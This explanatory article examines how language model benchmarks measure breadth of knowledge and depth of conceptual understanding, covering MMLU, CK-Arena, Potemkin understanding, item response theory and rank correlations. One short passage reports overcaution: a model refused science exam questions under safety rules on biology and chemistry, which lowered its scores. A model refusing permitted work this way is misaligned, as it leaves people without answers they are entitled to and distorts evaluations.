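# Breadth of Knowledge and Depth of Conceptual Understanding in Language Model Evaluation, and Why Interactive Tests May Rank Models Differently

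## What a test asks about, and how it asks

Language model evaluation means giving tasks to AI systems that generate text, scoring their output and comparing the scores. Researchers use the results to track progress, and buyers use them to choose between models. Many of the best-known tests consist of thousands of separate questions on a wide range of subjects. Some researchers have instead built tests around games or follow-up questions, and several report that these tests rank the same models differently.

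*Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two very different tasks about the same animals. In the first, a model answers a multiple-choice question about which of several animals is a primate. In the second, which the paper turns into a test called CK-Arena, the model plays a word game. It receives the word "monkey" while most of the other players receive "ape", and nobody knows who is in the majority. Each player describes its word in a sentence without naming it, and the players then vote out whoever seems to have the odd word. The model can safely say "It can grip things with its hands", because that fits both animals. "It usually has a tail" is also true of monkeys, but it would expose the model because apes don't have tails.

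A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. The science writer Ananya, in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, says that a benchmark usually has many instances of one kind of task and an overall measure such as accuracy. Each question is called an item, and sorting the models by score gives a ranking. The standard example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 16,000 multiple-choice items on 57 subjects. Ananya also reports a warning from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that a system that beats people on a benchmark named after a general ability may not be better than them at that ability. "Breadth" and "depth" are also names for general abilities, so they need definitions before anyone can compare the tests that use them.

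### Static and interactive tests

In a static test, the model answers each fixed item in a single turn, and its answers don't affect later items. In an interactive test, what the model must do next depends on what it and others have said before. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction between question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU and dialogue games such as Taboo, where one player tries to get another to guess a word without using certain forbidden words.

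Some tests only just count as interactive. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions to other models' correct answers. After one model named silicon as the main material in semiconductor devices, the next question asked for the advantages of using silicon there, and the model failed it. Each follow-up was based on the previous answer, but the examiners sent it without the earlier exchange because most models at the time could not manage a conversation of several rounds. The test is still interactive under the definition above, but in a weaker sense than the word game, where a player who loses track of earlier sentences has to guess when voting.

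### Breadth and two kinds of depth

Breadth means how many subjects and facts a model can answer questions about. Bai and colleagues tested it by asking ten questions in each of 1,000 domains.

"Depth" has no such settled meaning. In *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a benchmark of short questions that each require knowledge of a whole set of things, it means the number of set operations that lead to the answer. In Sheppert's *DepthCharge* (2026), it means how specialised the questions can get. Xu and colleagues use it to mean a grasp of how concepts relate. The last two senses are easy to confuse because the word "understanding" also appears in both papers.

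Factual depth is how specialised the facts within one subject can become before a model answers incorrectly. Sheppert measures it with questions in five tiers, from common knowledge through textbook and professional material to research from the past two years. A series of questions might begin with the cause of influenza and end with the mutations that make the virus resistant to the drug oseltamivir. Every question asks for a fact, in forms such as "What is" or "Name the". In principle, a model with a large enough store of facts could answer them all.

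Conceptual depth is how well a model can apply a concept, distinguish it from similar ones and relate its features to each other, beyond stating its definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a set of rules that describe objects. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules separate haikus from other poems, whereas Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809 is not, because no general rule follows from it. Someone who understands haikus can define the form, write one on a new topic and spot a false one.

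Educational researchers drew a similar distinction long before language models existed. In 1956 a group around Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, published a taxonomy of educational goals, partly so that universities could share test items. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) describes a later version that separates factual from conceptual knowledge. Factual knowledge covers the basic elements of a discipline, which are its terminology and specific details. Conceptual knowledge is "the interrelationships among the basic elements within a larger structure", including classifications, principles and theories. In a lesson on colonial America, the contents of the Stamp Act are factual knowledge, while the effects of such laws on different groups of colonists are conceptual knowledge.

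The revisers also fixed a flaw in the original, where Bloom's category "Knowledge" covered both a kind of content and the act of recalling it. They split these into a noun, for what the student knows, and a verb, for what the student does with it. The verbs run from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. The primate question is hard to file under "factual" on this grid, because deciding which animals are primates is a matter of classification, and Krathwohl lists classifications under conceptual knowledge. The question is shallow because of its verb, since the model only has to recognise the right option. The word game has much the same noun but more demanding verbs, since players compare, infer and compose. Conceptual depth as defined above therefore requires both conceptual content and some process beyond recall.

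A static test can evidently cover a good deal of conceptual ground without a conversation. In *Exploring the Cognitive Knowledge Structure of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave three OpenAI models 8,453 exercises from online courses, labelled for both the noun and the verb. The exercises were all single-choice, multiple-choice or true-or-false, yet they ranged from remembering facts to evaluating. The researchers left out only the "create" level, for lack of exercises. GPT-4 averaged 0.657, compared with 0.746 for students, and both models and students scored lower in the middle of the grid than at its ends.

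### Two variables in one claim

In an appendix comparing CK-Arena with older benchmarks, Xu and colleagues write that traditional benchmarks are very good at capturing the breadth of what a model knows, whereas their own game "probes depth of conceptual understanding" in social settings close to real life. They report, from what they call preliminary analysis, that strong scores on traditional benchmarks do not necessarily carry over to the game. They argue that results differ because "multi-agent interaction requires different cognitive processes than isolated question-answering".

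The part about breadth and depth concerns what a test asks about, while the explanation that follows concerns how it asks. The paper's example combines the two. A model may know that soccer and basketball are both sports and still struggle to describe one while hiding among players who have the other as their word. The paper calls the missing skill "conceptual understanding + strategic reasoning".

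A test can ask about broad facts or the structure of concepts, and it can use single prompts or conversation, which makes four kinds of test. Researchers have built at least one of each. The combination of broad facts and conversation is the easiest to overlook. *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is an example. It starts from an item in MMLU or a similar benchmark, and a second language model then questions the model being tested on the same subject for up to five rounds. Mancoridis and colleagues test the structure of concepts with single prompts.

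| | Single questions | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad facts** | MMLU: multiple-choice items on 57 subjects | KIEval, by Yu and colleagues: benchmark items followed by a dialogue on the same subject |
| **Structure of a concept** | The Potemkin benchmark, by Mancoridis and colleagues: define a concept, then classify, write and edit examples of it | CK-Arena, by Xu and colleagues: describe a word among players who may hold a related one |

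DepthCharge does not fit exactly into any cell. Its questions follow from the model's own answers, but they test specialised facts, while the top row covers broad ones, so it would need its own row.

The claim about CK-Arena compares the top left cell with the bottom right, and a comparison between opposite corners cannot show which variable moved the ranking. Some invented numbers make the problem plain. Suppose that all these tests used one scale, and that model P led model Q by 4 points on MMLU but trailed it by 6 in the game. P's lead has changed by −10. Write L for P's lead on a given test, and the change breaks into two steps:

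L(CK-Arena) − L(MMLU) = [L(Potemkin) − L(MMLU)] + [L(CK-Arena) − L(Potemkin)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the content while still asking single questions. The second is the effect of moving to interaction while the content stays conceptual. Someone who has results only from MMLU and CK-Arena can calculate the sum of the two brackets, but not either one separately. The whole −10 might come from content, if Q better understands how monkeys differ from apes. It might come entirely from format, if Q is better at following what five other players have said, or at bluffing. The split could also be +3 and −13, with P stronger on concepts and much weaker in interaction.

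A result on the Potemkin benchmark would determine the split along this route. The route through KIEval might give a different split, which would mean the effect of interaction depends on what the interaction is about. Finding out would require testing the same models in all four cells.

Published results are not yet available in that form. Yu and colleagues tested seven models from the generation of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, none of which were tested in CK-Arena. Neighbouring cells also differ in more than the one variable that should separate them. KIEval keeps MMLU's subject matter but uses free-text answers instead of option letters, and GPT-4 rates each reply for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness instead of checking it against an answer key. The Potemkin benchmark also requires written answers, some of which people graded by hand.

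Other comparisons between static and interactive tests have the same weakness. Momentè and colleagues compare MMLU with a group of games that includes Wordle, so the content changes from academic subjects to guessing a hidden word along with the format. Sheppert compares DepthCharge with MMLU and other benchmarks and concludes that breadth and depth are distinct dimensions of capability. However, DepthCharge's questions are more specialised than those in the other benchmarks and also follow the model's own answers.

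### How far two rankings agree

Real tests use different scales. MMLU produces a percentage and CK-Arena a rating like those used in chess, so researchers often compare how the tests rank models instead of comparing the scores. A rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the same models. It ranges from −1, if one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, if the orders are identical. A value near 0 means that a model's rank on one test does little to predict its rank on the other.

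Sheppert reports how several anonymous models rank on both MMLU and DepthCharge. Three of them rank in the order A, B, C on MMLU and A, C, B on DepthCharge.

Kendall's τ, one of the two common coefficients, works through the pairs. Both tests put A above B and A above C, but they disagree about B and C. That makes two agreements and one disagreement out of three pairs, so τ = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Spearman's ρ looks instead at how many places each model moves. A stays where it is, while B and C move by one place each. The squares of these moves add up to 2, and the formula, in which n is the number of models and d the places each one moves, gives

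ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5

The same two rankings thus yield 0.33 or 0.5, depending on the coefficient. Both coefficients ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so B and C count as having changed places whether their scores differ slightly or widely.

Three models are also far too few to support a conclusion. Three of their six possible orders give a ρ of 0.5 or more, so a random ranking would agree with MMLU at least this well half the time. Adding Sheppert's model D, which is fourth on MMLU and second on DepthCharge, lowers ρ to 0.2 and τ to 0. Even a coefficient from a hundred models would not show why the rankings differ. B may have dropped below C because its specialised knowledge runs out sooner, or because it is worse at answering questions built on its own answers.

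## How a broad knowledge test produces a score

Most of these comparisons use MMLU as the broad knowledge test. Its test set has 14,042 questions on subjects such as college biology, formal logic and business ethics. Each question has four answer options, one of which is marked as correct in an answer key. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the marked option, and leaderboards rank models by that score. Random guessing would score about 25%.

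### Precision, and what the average leaves out

Using many questions makes the average score precise. If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run, its score on n questions typically differs from 80% by √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). That is 4 percentage points for 100 questions and about 0.34 points for 14,042. Spreading the questions over 57 subjects also prevents a model from ranking high because it does well in just one, so the test is a very good way to estimate breadth.

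The uncertainty is larger when generalising to subjects outside the test. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, point out that questions within a subject share their topic, source and authors. In their analysis of item difficulty, they put the effective sample size closer to 57 than to 14,042. If a model's accuracy varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 12 points, its average has a standard error of about 12/√57, or 1.6 points, as an estimate of its accuracy over all the subjects that the designers could have chosen. Comparisons between two models are less affected, because a hard subject lowers both scores.

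The average also depends on how many questions each subject contributes. MMLU's designers classify 19 subjects, with 3,153 questions, as science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The other 38 subjects supply 10,889 questions, or 77.55% of the test. A model that answered 60% of the STEM questions and 90% of the rest correctly would score about 83%, while one that got 90% of the STEM questions and 60% of the rest would score about 67%. Both would average 75% if the two groups counted equally.

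Accuracy does vary this much within real models. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) turned facts from the public database Wikidata into 18,486 multiple-choice questions in 14 domains and tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The gap between a model's best and worst domains ranged from 19.3 to 36.4 points. However, the models largely shared their strengths and weaknesses. Psychology and behaviour was the best domain for 17 of them, and the median Spearman correlation between two models' accuracy across the domains was 0.858. An average can therefore describe every model poorly and still rank the models in much the same order as most of the domains would.

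Small changes in wording can change the ranking even more. Chetvergov and colleagues asked each question under seven neutral instructions. Under the concise one, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from its usual 36.92% to 10.39%, while Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct rose from its usual 22.73% to 37.50%. This reversed their order, although the questions, options and correct answers stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.58%, below the 8.64% expected from guessing, because it mostly chose the option "I don't know". MMLU doesn't offer that option, so guessing when unsure can't lower a model's score.

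### Saturation and the successors of MMLU

MMLU is saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In June 2026, the fifth-place model on the leaderboard of the aggregator LLM Stats had 90.6%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, has long tables of results that don't include MMLU. Even a model that knows its subject can lose points because some of the questions appear to be faulty. Paquin and Jain matched 5,984 questions to an earlier check of MMLU by other researchers, who had flagged 374 of them (6.25%) as faulty.

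MMLU-Pro was meant to give the top models room to improve again. It has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, with ten options instead of four, which lowers the score from guessing to about 10%. According to LLM Stats' *MMLU-Pro*, its designers also removed trivial questions, and accuracy fell by 16 to 33% compared with MMLU. Most of that room is now gone. The top three results in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* lie between 89.5% and 89.8%, and two of them belong to the same model at different settings. That 0.3-point range is about the size of the sampling error in a single score on 12,000 questions.

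GPQA covers more specialized science. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, and people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%. Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. In OpenAI's table, six leading models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on this subset, a difference of about seven questions. Each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.7 points, so the scores are barely precise enough to rank the top models.

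Scores on two other designs still have room to rise. SimpleQA has no answer options, so a model has to produce a short fact from memory. Google DeepMind's *Evals* describes a revised version, SimpleQA Verified, with 1,000 prompts. OpenAI's tables have no row for SimpleQA either, but a related test of knowledge and made-up answers, AA-Omniscience, still separated the leading models in mid-2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs it, gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40 in June, 7 points above the previous best. The scoring rule matters a good deal in such a test. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. The points it gained by attempting more questions were offset by the points it lost for more wrong answers, and the two models tied.

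Humanity's Last Exam spreads the leading models out the most. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes it as 2,500 questions from experts in hundreds of disciplines. OpenAI's table has results on both this exam and GPQA Diamond for four models:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% |
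| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% |

Four of the six pairs of models change order between the columns, one pair keeps its order, and one pair ties on GPQA Diamond. Both tests consist of separate expert questions, so rankings can differ even when neither test is interactive. The evidence is thin, though, because three of the four reversals involve GPT-6 Astra and the other involves a gap of 0.2 points on the exam. The exam results also come from models with access to tools, so they don't depend only on the models' stored knowledge.

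Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of model. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in a run by Artificial Analysis, about 11 points below its figure in the table. The model refused 9% of the questions in that run. On GPQA Diamond, the evaluation company Vals AI gave the same model 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The refusals came from safety rules about fields such as biology and chemistry, so the lower score is a poor measure of how much science the model knows.

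### Item response theory

A percentage treats every item alike. Getting an easy item right counts as much as getting a hard one right, and an item that weak and strong models answer equally well counts as much as one that separates them. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test takers and the properties of the items together. Paquin and Jain use a version with two parameters for each item:

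P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers an item correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, where 0 is roughly the average ability and 1 is one standard deviation above it. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The item's discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises as ability increases.

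On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination a = 2, models with abilities 1 and −1 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 of answering correctly. With a = 0.2, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so a correct answer is very little evidence of which model is better. Two models with the same percentage of correct answers can therefore have different estimated abilities, if one of them got its correct answers on items that discriminate better.

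The formula fits MMLU poorly in one respect. It allows P to fall to zero for a very weak model, but a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. A third parameter, c = 0.25, sets a floor by changing the probability to c + (1 − c)P. Paquin and Jain estimate difficulties without the floor and add it later, for a question where guessing would distort the result.

Paquin and Jain used data from 1,000 open-weight models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test has 14,042 items, so the data include about 14 million right or wrong answers. Many of the models are near copies, and only 869 are distinct. The difficulty estimates are still very stable. When Paquin and Jain split the models into two random halves and estimated difficulty in each, the results correlated at 0.992.

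### One ability or two?

The formula assumes that each model has a single ability. To test this, Paquin and Jain fitted a second version that gives each model two abilities, one for STEM items and one for all others. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. If they were the same, the correlation would be 1, but the estimated probability that it exceeds 0.99 was practically zero. A separate calculation from ordinary subscores gave a correlation of 0.977. The two-ability version also predicted held-out answers better.

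Paquin and Jain conclude that the two parts of MMLU don't measure a single interchangeable ability. This is right in a strict statistical sense, but the difference is small. The two abilities have a correlation of 0.965, which means they share about 93% of their variance. Treating them as separate improved prediction by 243.6 nats, a unit of log-likelihood, over 703,696 held-back answers. This is equivalent to a relative increase of about 0.035% in the probability that the statistical model gave each observed result. For 83.5% of the language models, the two abilities were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The models that were stronger in STEM by more than this were tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which had a gap of 0.88 standard deviations.

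These figures are a good argument for using one score, at least to place a model within the whole population. But the models range from 3.2 million parameters to more than 180 billion, and almost any two tests will agree on a set that includes both models that barely do better than guessing and models that answer most questions correctly. The differences among the best few models are much smaller, and the agreement across 1,000 models is weaker evidence that two tests would rank those few the same way.

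Paquin and Jain also checked how many of the 50 models with the highest overall scores were among the 50 best in STEM. They found that 78% were, so 22% of the models would be different if a buyer who needed STEM ability chose the top 50 by overall score instead of STEM score. On the non-STEM items, 92% of the overall top 50 were also in the top 50. This overlap is higher partly because non-STEM items make up more than three quarters of the overall score.

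The 22% change in the top 50 matters to a buyer, but it is weak evidence that STEM is a separate ability. A shorter test is noisier and will displace some models whatever subjects it covers. When Paquin and Jain replaced the STEM items with the same number of random items, 14.4% of the top 50 changed, and the difference from 22% was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). When they drew whole subjects at random, 19 at a time, the figure was 22.4%, so any third of the subjects would change the top 50 about as much as STEM does. They say the 22% should not count as independent evidence for two abilities. Seven pairs of duplicate models also give a sense of the noise, since the two copies ranked up to 11 places apart overall and up to 23 apart in STEM.

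### Does MMLU mainly measure retrieval?

Paquin and Jain also conclude that the overall score mainly reflects how well a model retrieves facts, not how well it reasons. Their working assumption is that STEM items tend to need reasoning while other items tend to need recall, and they try to show that items in the two groups are hard for different reasons. Since most items are outside STEM, the overall score would depend more on recall.

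To find out what makes questions hard, the researchers computed nine features from each question's wording. Two represent reasoning: the number of logical operations and the length of the longest chain of them. Two represent the demand for facts: how rare the words are and how many of them are names. The other five cover grammar, abstractness, nesting of meaning and negation. The researchers then used a regression to predict each question's difficulty from its features.

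Together, the nine features explained 3.57% of the variance in difficulty. An item's subject alone explained about 13.5%. A neural network that read the whole item, including the options, explained about 12.7%, so most of what makes an MMLU question hard for these models doesn't show in its text. Paquin and Jain expected a low figure because their features deliberately leave out the content of the questions. Their reasoning is fair, and much of the unexplained variance may well come from whether models know the relevant facts, but the regression doesn't demonstrate this.

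The individual coefficients give even less support to the idea that non-STEM items mostly test recall. Each extra unit of reasoning chain length raised difficulty by 0.060 in STEM and 0.062 elsewhere, although it should matter less for items that mostly require recall. Rare words, which should signal obscure facts, had almost no relation to difficulty outside STEM. Names were the only one of the nine features whose effect differed reliably between the groups after the strictest corrections. They made STEM questions harder and had no effect on the others. Paquin and Jain suggest that names act as constraints in STEM problems and as memory cues elsewhere. This is possible, but a coefficient of zero is not evidence that names helped on non-STEM questions.

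They also tested whether stronger models lose more accuracy as the reasoning chain in STEM questions gets longer, and found a small effect after accounting for guessing. The raw correlation between a model's ability and its sensitivity to chain length was −0.77, but simulated data with no such effect produced −0.90, because a weak model that already scores near 25%, the level expected from guessing, has little left to lose on harder questions. When the formula included this guessing floor, an increase of one standard deviation in chain length lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.300 for a model of average ability and by 0.386 for a model one unit above it.

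Paquin and Jain cite an experiment that is better evidence for the retrieval view than a regression on wording, because it changes how much a model reasons while keeping the questions the same. Wang and colleagues, who built MMLU-Pro, had models write out their reasoning before answering. This greatly improved accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but it didn't improve accuracy on MMLU and sometimes lowered it. They concluded that MMLU depends mostly on knowledge. The experiment dates from 2024, however, and the balance between knowledge and reasoning may be different for later models.

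### Other ways to find out what a benchmark measures

Researchers can read test items and label what they demand, rather than inferring it from their difficulty. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom’s Taxonomy*, did this for 43 tasks from benchmarks that developers had used to present models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Two computer scientists assigned each task to a level of Bloom’s revised taxonomy. They placed one task under remembering, 11 under understanding, 15 under applying, 16 under analysing and none under evaluating or creating. They also classified the tasks by type of knowledge, labelling 9 as factual, 20 as conceptual and 14 as procedural.

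By this count, standard benchmarks rarely test plain recall, and nearly half of the tasks involve conceptual content. But the labels for type of knowledge are much less reliable than the labels for process. Huber and Niklaus had four language models label the same tasks and measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between the human and model labels averaged 0.63 for process and only 0.31 for type of knowledge. The only task labeled as remembering is also an odd choice, because the model has to count the objects listed in a sentence, not recall a stored fact.

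Huber and Niklaus found the method hard to apply to MMLU because questions within one subject belong to different levels. In college biology, one question may require recalling a simple fact and the next may require complex reasoning about a specific scenario. Reporting MMLU scores by subject would solve the weighting problem described above, but it would still mix recall with reasoning.

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, worked on the models themselves. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, contextual recall and long-term knowledge, and had a language model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Then they estimated how much each weight in a model contributed to its answers on one set of questions, and set the top 1.024% to zero. They restricted this to the layers that process each position in the text separately, because damage to the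 layers that connect positions destroyed the model's fluency. Finally they ran the damaged model on ten ordinary benchmarks and calculated an Ability Impact Score:

AIS = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

A score near 1 means the benchmark depends heavily on the ability, and a score of 0 means it doesn't depend on it at all. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 77.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, and 73.5% after losing the weights for contextual recall. Chance accuracy is zero because the model has to produce the answer itself, so the score is the drop of 0.038 divided by 0.773, or about 0.05.

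Kim and colleagues found that every benchmark drew on several abilities, and that benchmarks with similar labels drew on different abilities. LogiQA, which is supposed to test logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction. Ten specialists checked a sample of the questions for the ten abilities and matched 92.2% of them to the intended ability, so the questions seem sound.

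It is less clear that the removed weights correspond to the named abilities. Removing quantitative reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04, and on Natural Questions Open, a set of short factual questions, from 17.9% to 13.6%, an impact of 0.24. Arithmetic can hardly matter six times as much for factual questions as for mathematical word problems. More likely, the model's recall of facts was already fragile, so almost any damage would remove a large share of its few correct answers. The profiles also varied between the three models in the study, with an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical. The ten benchmarks did not include MMLU.

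Researchers can measure which topics a benchmark covers without altering the model. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2026), Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature gets a short description, such as discussions of English Premier League football. The researchers ran a benchmark's questions through the model and divided each feature's activity by the average across all features. A result of 1 means average coverage, and a result near 0 means the benchmark misses the topic.

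In a set of ten benchmarks, 314 features, or about 1%, were missing from all ten. Many of them concerned the assistant itself, such as explaining its limitations or why it needs more information. Every benchmark except one lacked at least 30% of the features. This gap is less serious than it sounds because most features have nothing to do with any given benchmark. When Bohacek and colleagues had a language model judge relevance, it found between 4.9% and 34.5% of the features relevant, depending on the benchmark. In a separate analysis of MMLU, the missing topics included the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis.

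Bohacek and colleagues call these features concepts, but a single event such as the Cuban Missile Crisis is not a concept in Mancoridis and colleagues' sense. Missing topics of this kind are gaps in breadth. A benchmark can also activate a feature without testing the concept behind it. For example, every question that mentions monkeys might activate a feature for primates, even if no question asks how monkeys differ from apes.

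## Testing understanding of a concept with single questions

The Potemkin benchmark by Mancoridis and colleagues tests conceptual depth with single questions. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers the questions a person could only be expected to get right by understanding the concept, but doesn't understand it. The benchmark is named after Potemkin villages, which were façades made to look like a town.

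### Why a few questions are enough for people

In this argument, X is the set of all texts relevant to a concept. For the haiku, X contains poems and statements about the form, such as "a haiku has three lines". An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct, and any other is a misunderstanding, even if it differs from f\* on only one text.

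No examiner can ask a student about every possible poem. A few questions are enough because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and each way produces a regular pattern of errors. Someone who thinks that the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues write F_h for the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts that singles out the correct interpretation from the others in F_h:

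if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose F_h has three members: the correct 5-7-5 rule, a mistaken 5-8-5 rule, and the belief that any three-line poem is a haiku. A single poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is then a keystone set. Someone with either misunderstanding would accept the poem as a haiku, so a person who rejects it must have the correct rule. Asking for a definition can also work, because a person who states the 5-7-5 rule shows that they have neither misunderstanding.

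A system that rejects every poem would pass the test with the 5-8-5 poem but would also reject every real haiku. The examiner had no reason to guard against this, because no person interprets haikus that way. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. A keystone set for people also works for models if F_l is the same as F_h. But if F_l contains interpretations that no person has, a model may answer the whole keystone set correctly and still be wrong about other texts, each of which is called a potemkin.

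Exam scores are still meaningful, because a model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions should also answer about 95% of the other questions from the same source. But it's doubtful that the score predicts how well the model does a different task, such as writing a haiku rather than defining one. People who use MMLU scores as evidence of understanding assume that it does, since many MMLU questions come from exams for people.

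### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

To find out how often the step fails, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one and graded the 224 definitions themselves. Of these, 211 (94.2%) were correct. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone and then looked at three ways of using the same concept.

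In classification, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. The researchers prepared five true and five false examples for each literary technique and game theory concept. For the biases, they took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had psychologists judge whether two of the 11 biases were present in each post.

In the generation task, the model had to write a new example that met extra conditions, such as a haiku about friendship containing the word "shield". In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. One haiku's first line was missing everything before the word "man", so the model had to add four syllables. GPT-4o had correctly described the 5-7-5 pattern but failed to complete the poem.

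The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers double the share. A model that misclassifies 11 of 40 examples has an error rate of 0.275 and a potemkin rate of 0.55. A model that guesses would misclassify about 20, for a potemkin rate of about 1.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
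|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

(The main table of the conference version prints 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, but its detailed results and the average of the seven models both give 0.55.)

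Classification looks like the hardest task in the table only because its error rate is doubled. The models got 27.5% of the classification questions wrong, compared with 40% of the generation and editing tasks. Neither scale makes the three tasks fully comparable, because random guessing can produce a correct classification but not a valid haiku.

The extra conditions also make it hard to tell what a failure in generation means. In game theory, a prompt could ask for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory task of this kind. Some of those failures may come from losing track of nine pairs of numbers rather than from misunderstanding Pareto optimality. The same two models had rates of 0.18 and 0.27 when asked for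 examples of psychological biases.

### One ranking by depth, or several?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first or second on all three tasks, and Qwen2-VL is last or tied for last. The order of the other models varies by task. DeepSeek-R1's rank changes most, from first in classification to tied for last in editing. With tied models assigned their average rank, Spearman's ρ is 0.63 between classification and generation, 0.74 between generation and editing, and 0.24 between classification and editing. Without DeepSeek-R1, the last figure would be 0.82.

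Most of the differences behind these ranks are small compared with the uncertainty. In classification, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude are 0.02 apart, and each rate has a standard error of 0.05. The standard error of the difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07, so the data can't show which of the two is better. Only two of the 21 pairs of models are more than two standard errors apart in classification, compared with one in generation, where each model had at most one task per concept, and nine in editing. Chance alone would produce about one such pair in 21. The calculation is somewhat conservative, because the models mostly answered the same questions and a paired comparison would be more precise.

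Editing separates the models best because it has the most data, but 630 of the 791 edits came from game theory, where a program could check the answers. The overall order in editing therefore mainly reflects skill at altering payoff tables. DeepSeek-R1 does drop in editing, where its rate is clearly higher than those of four other models. Its first place in classification is much less certain and varies by subject. Its classification rate was the lowest of all seven models in game theory, at 0.18, but tied for the highest in psychological biases, at 0.82.

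The benchmark supports a rough ranking, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet near the top and Qwen2-VL at the bottom, but it does not reliably order the five models between them. If two tests of depth, both made of single questions about the same 32 concepts, can give different results for DeepSeek-R1, then different rankings on MMLU and one test of depth would not establish that breadth and depth rank models differently.

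### Models as judges of their own answers

A model could have a high potemkin rate because it has a consistent but wrong idea of the concept, or because it applies the concept differently from one prompt to the next. A model that consistently believed haikus follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would write 5-8-5 poems and then accept them as haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for inconsistency by asking nine models to write five true and five false instances of each concept. In a separate query for each instance, they asked the model that wrote it whether it was an example of the concept.

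The incoherence score is the share of mismatches, again doubled so that guessing would give 1. The overall score was 0.22, so the models' answers were inconsistent in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o had the highest score, at 0.64, and o3-mini the lowest, at 0.02. In an example outside this experiment, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a line that had to rhyme with "out" with the word "soft", and then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

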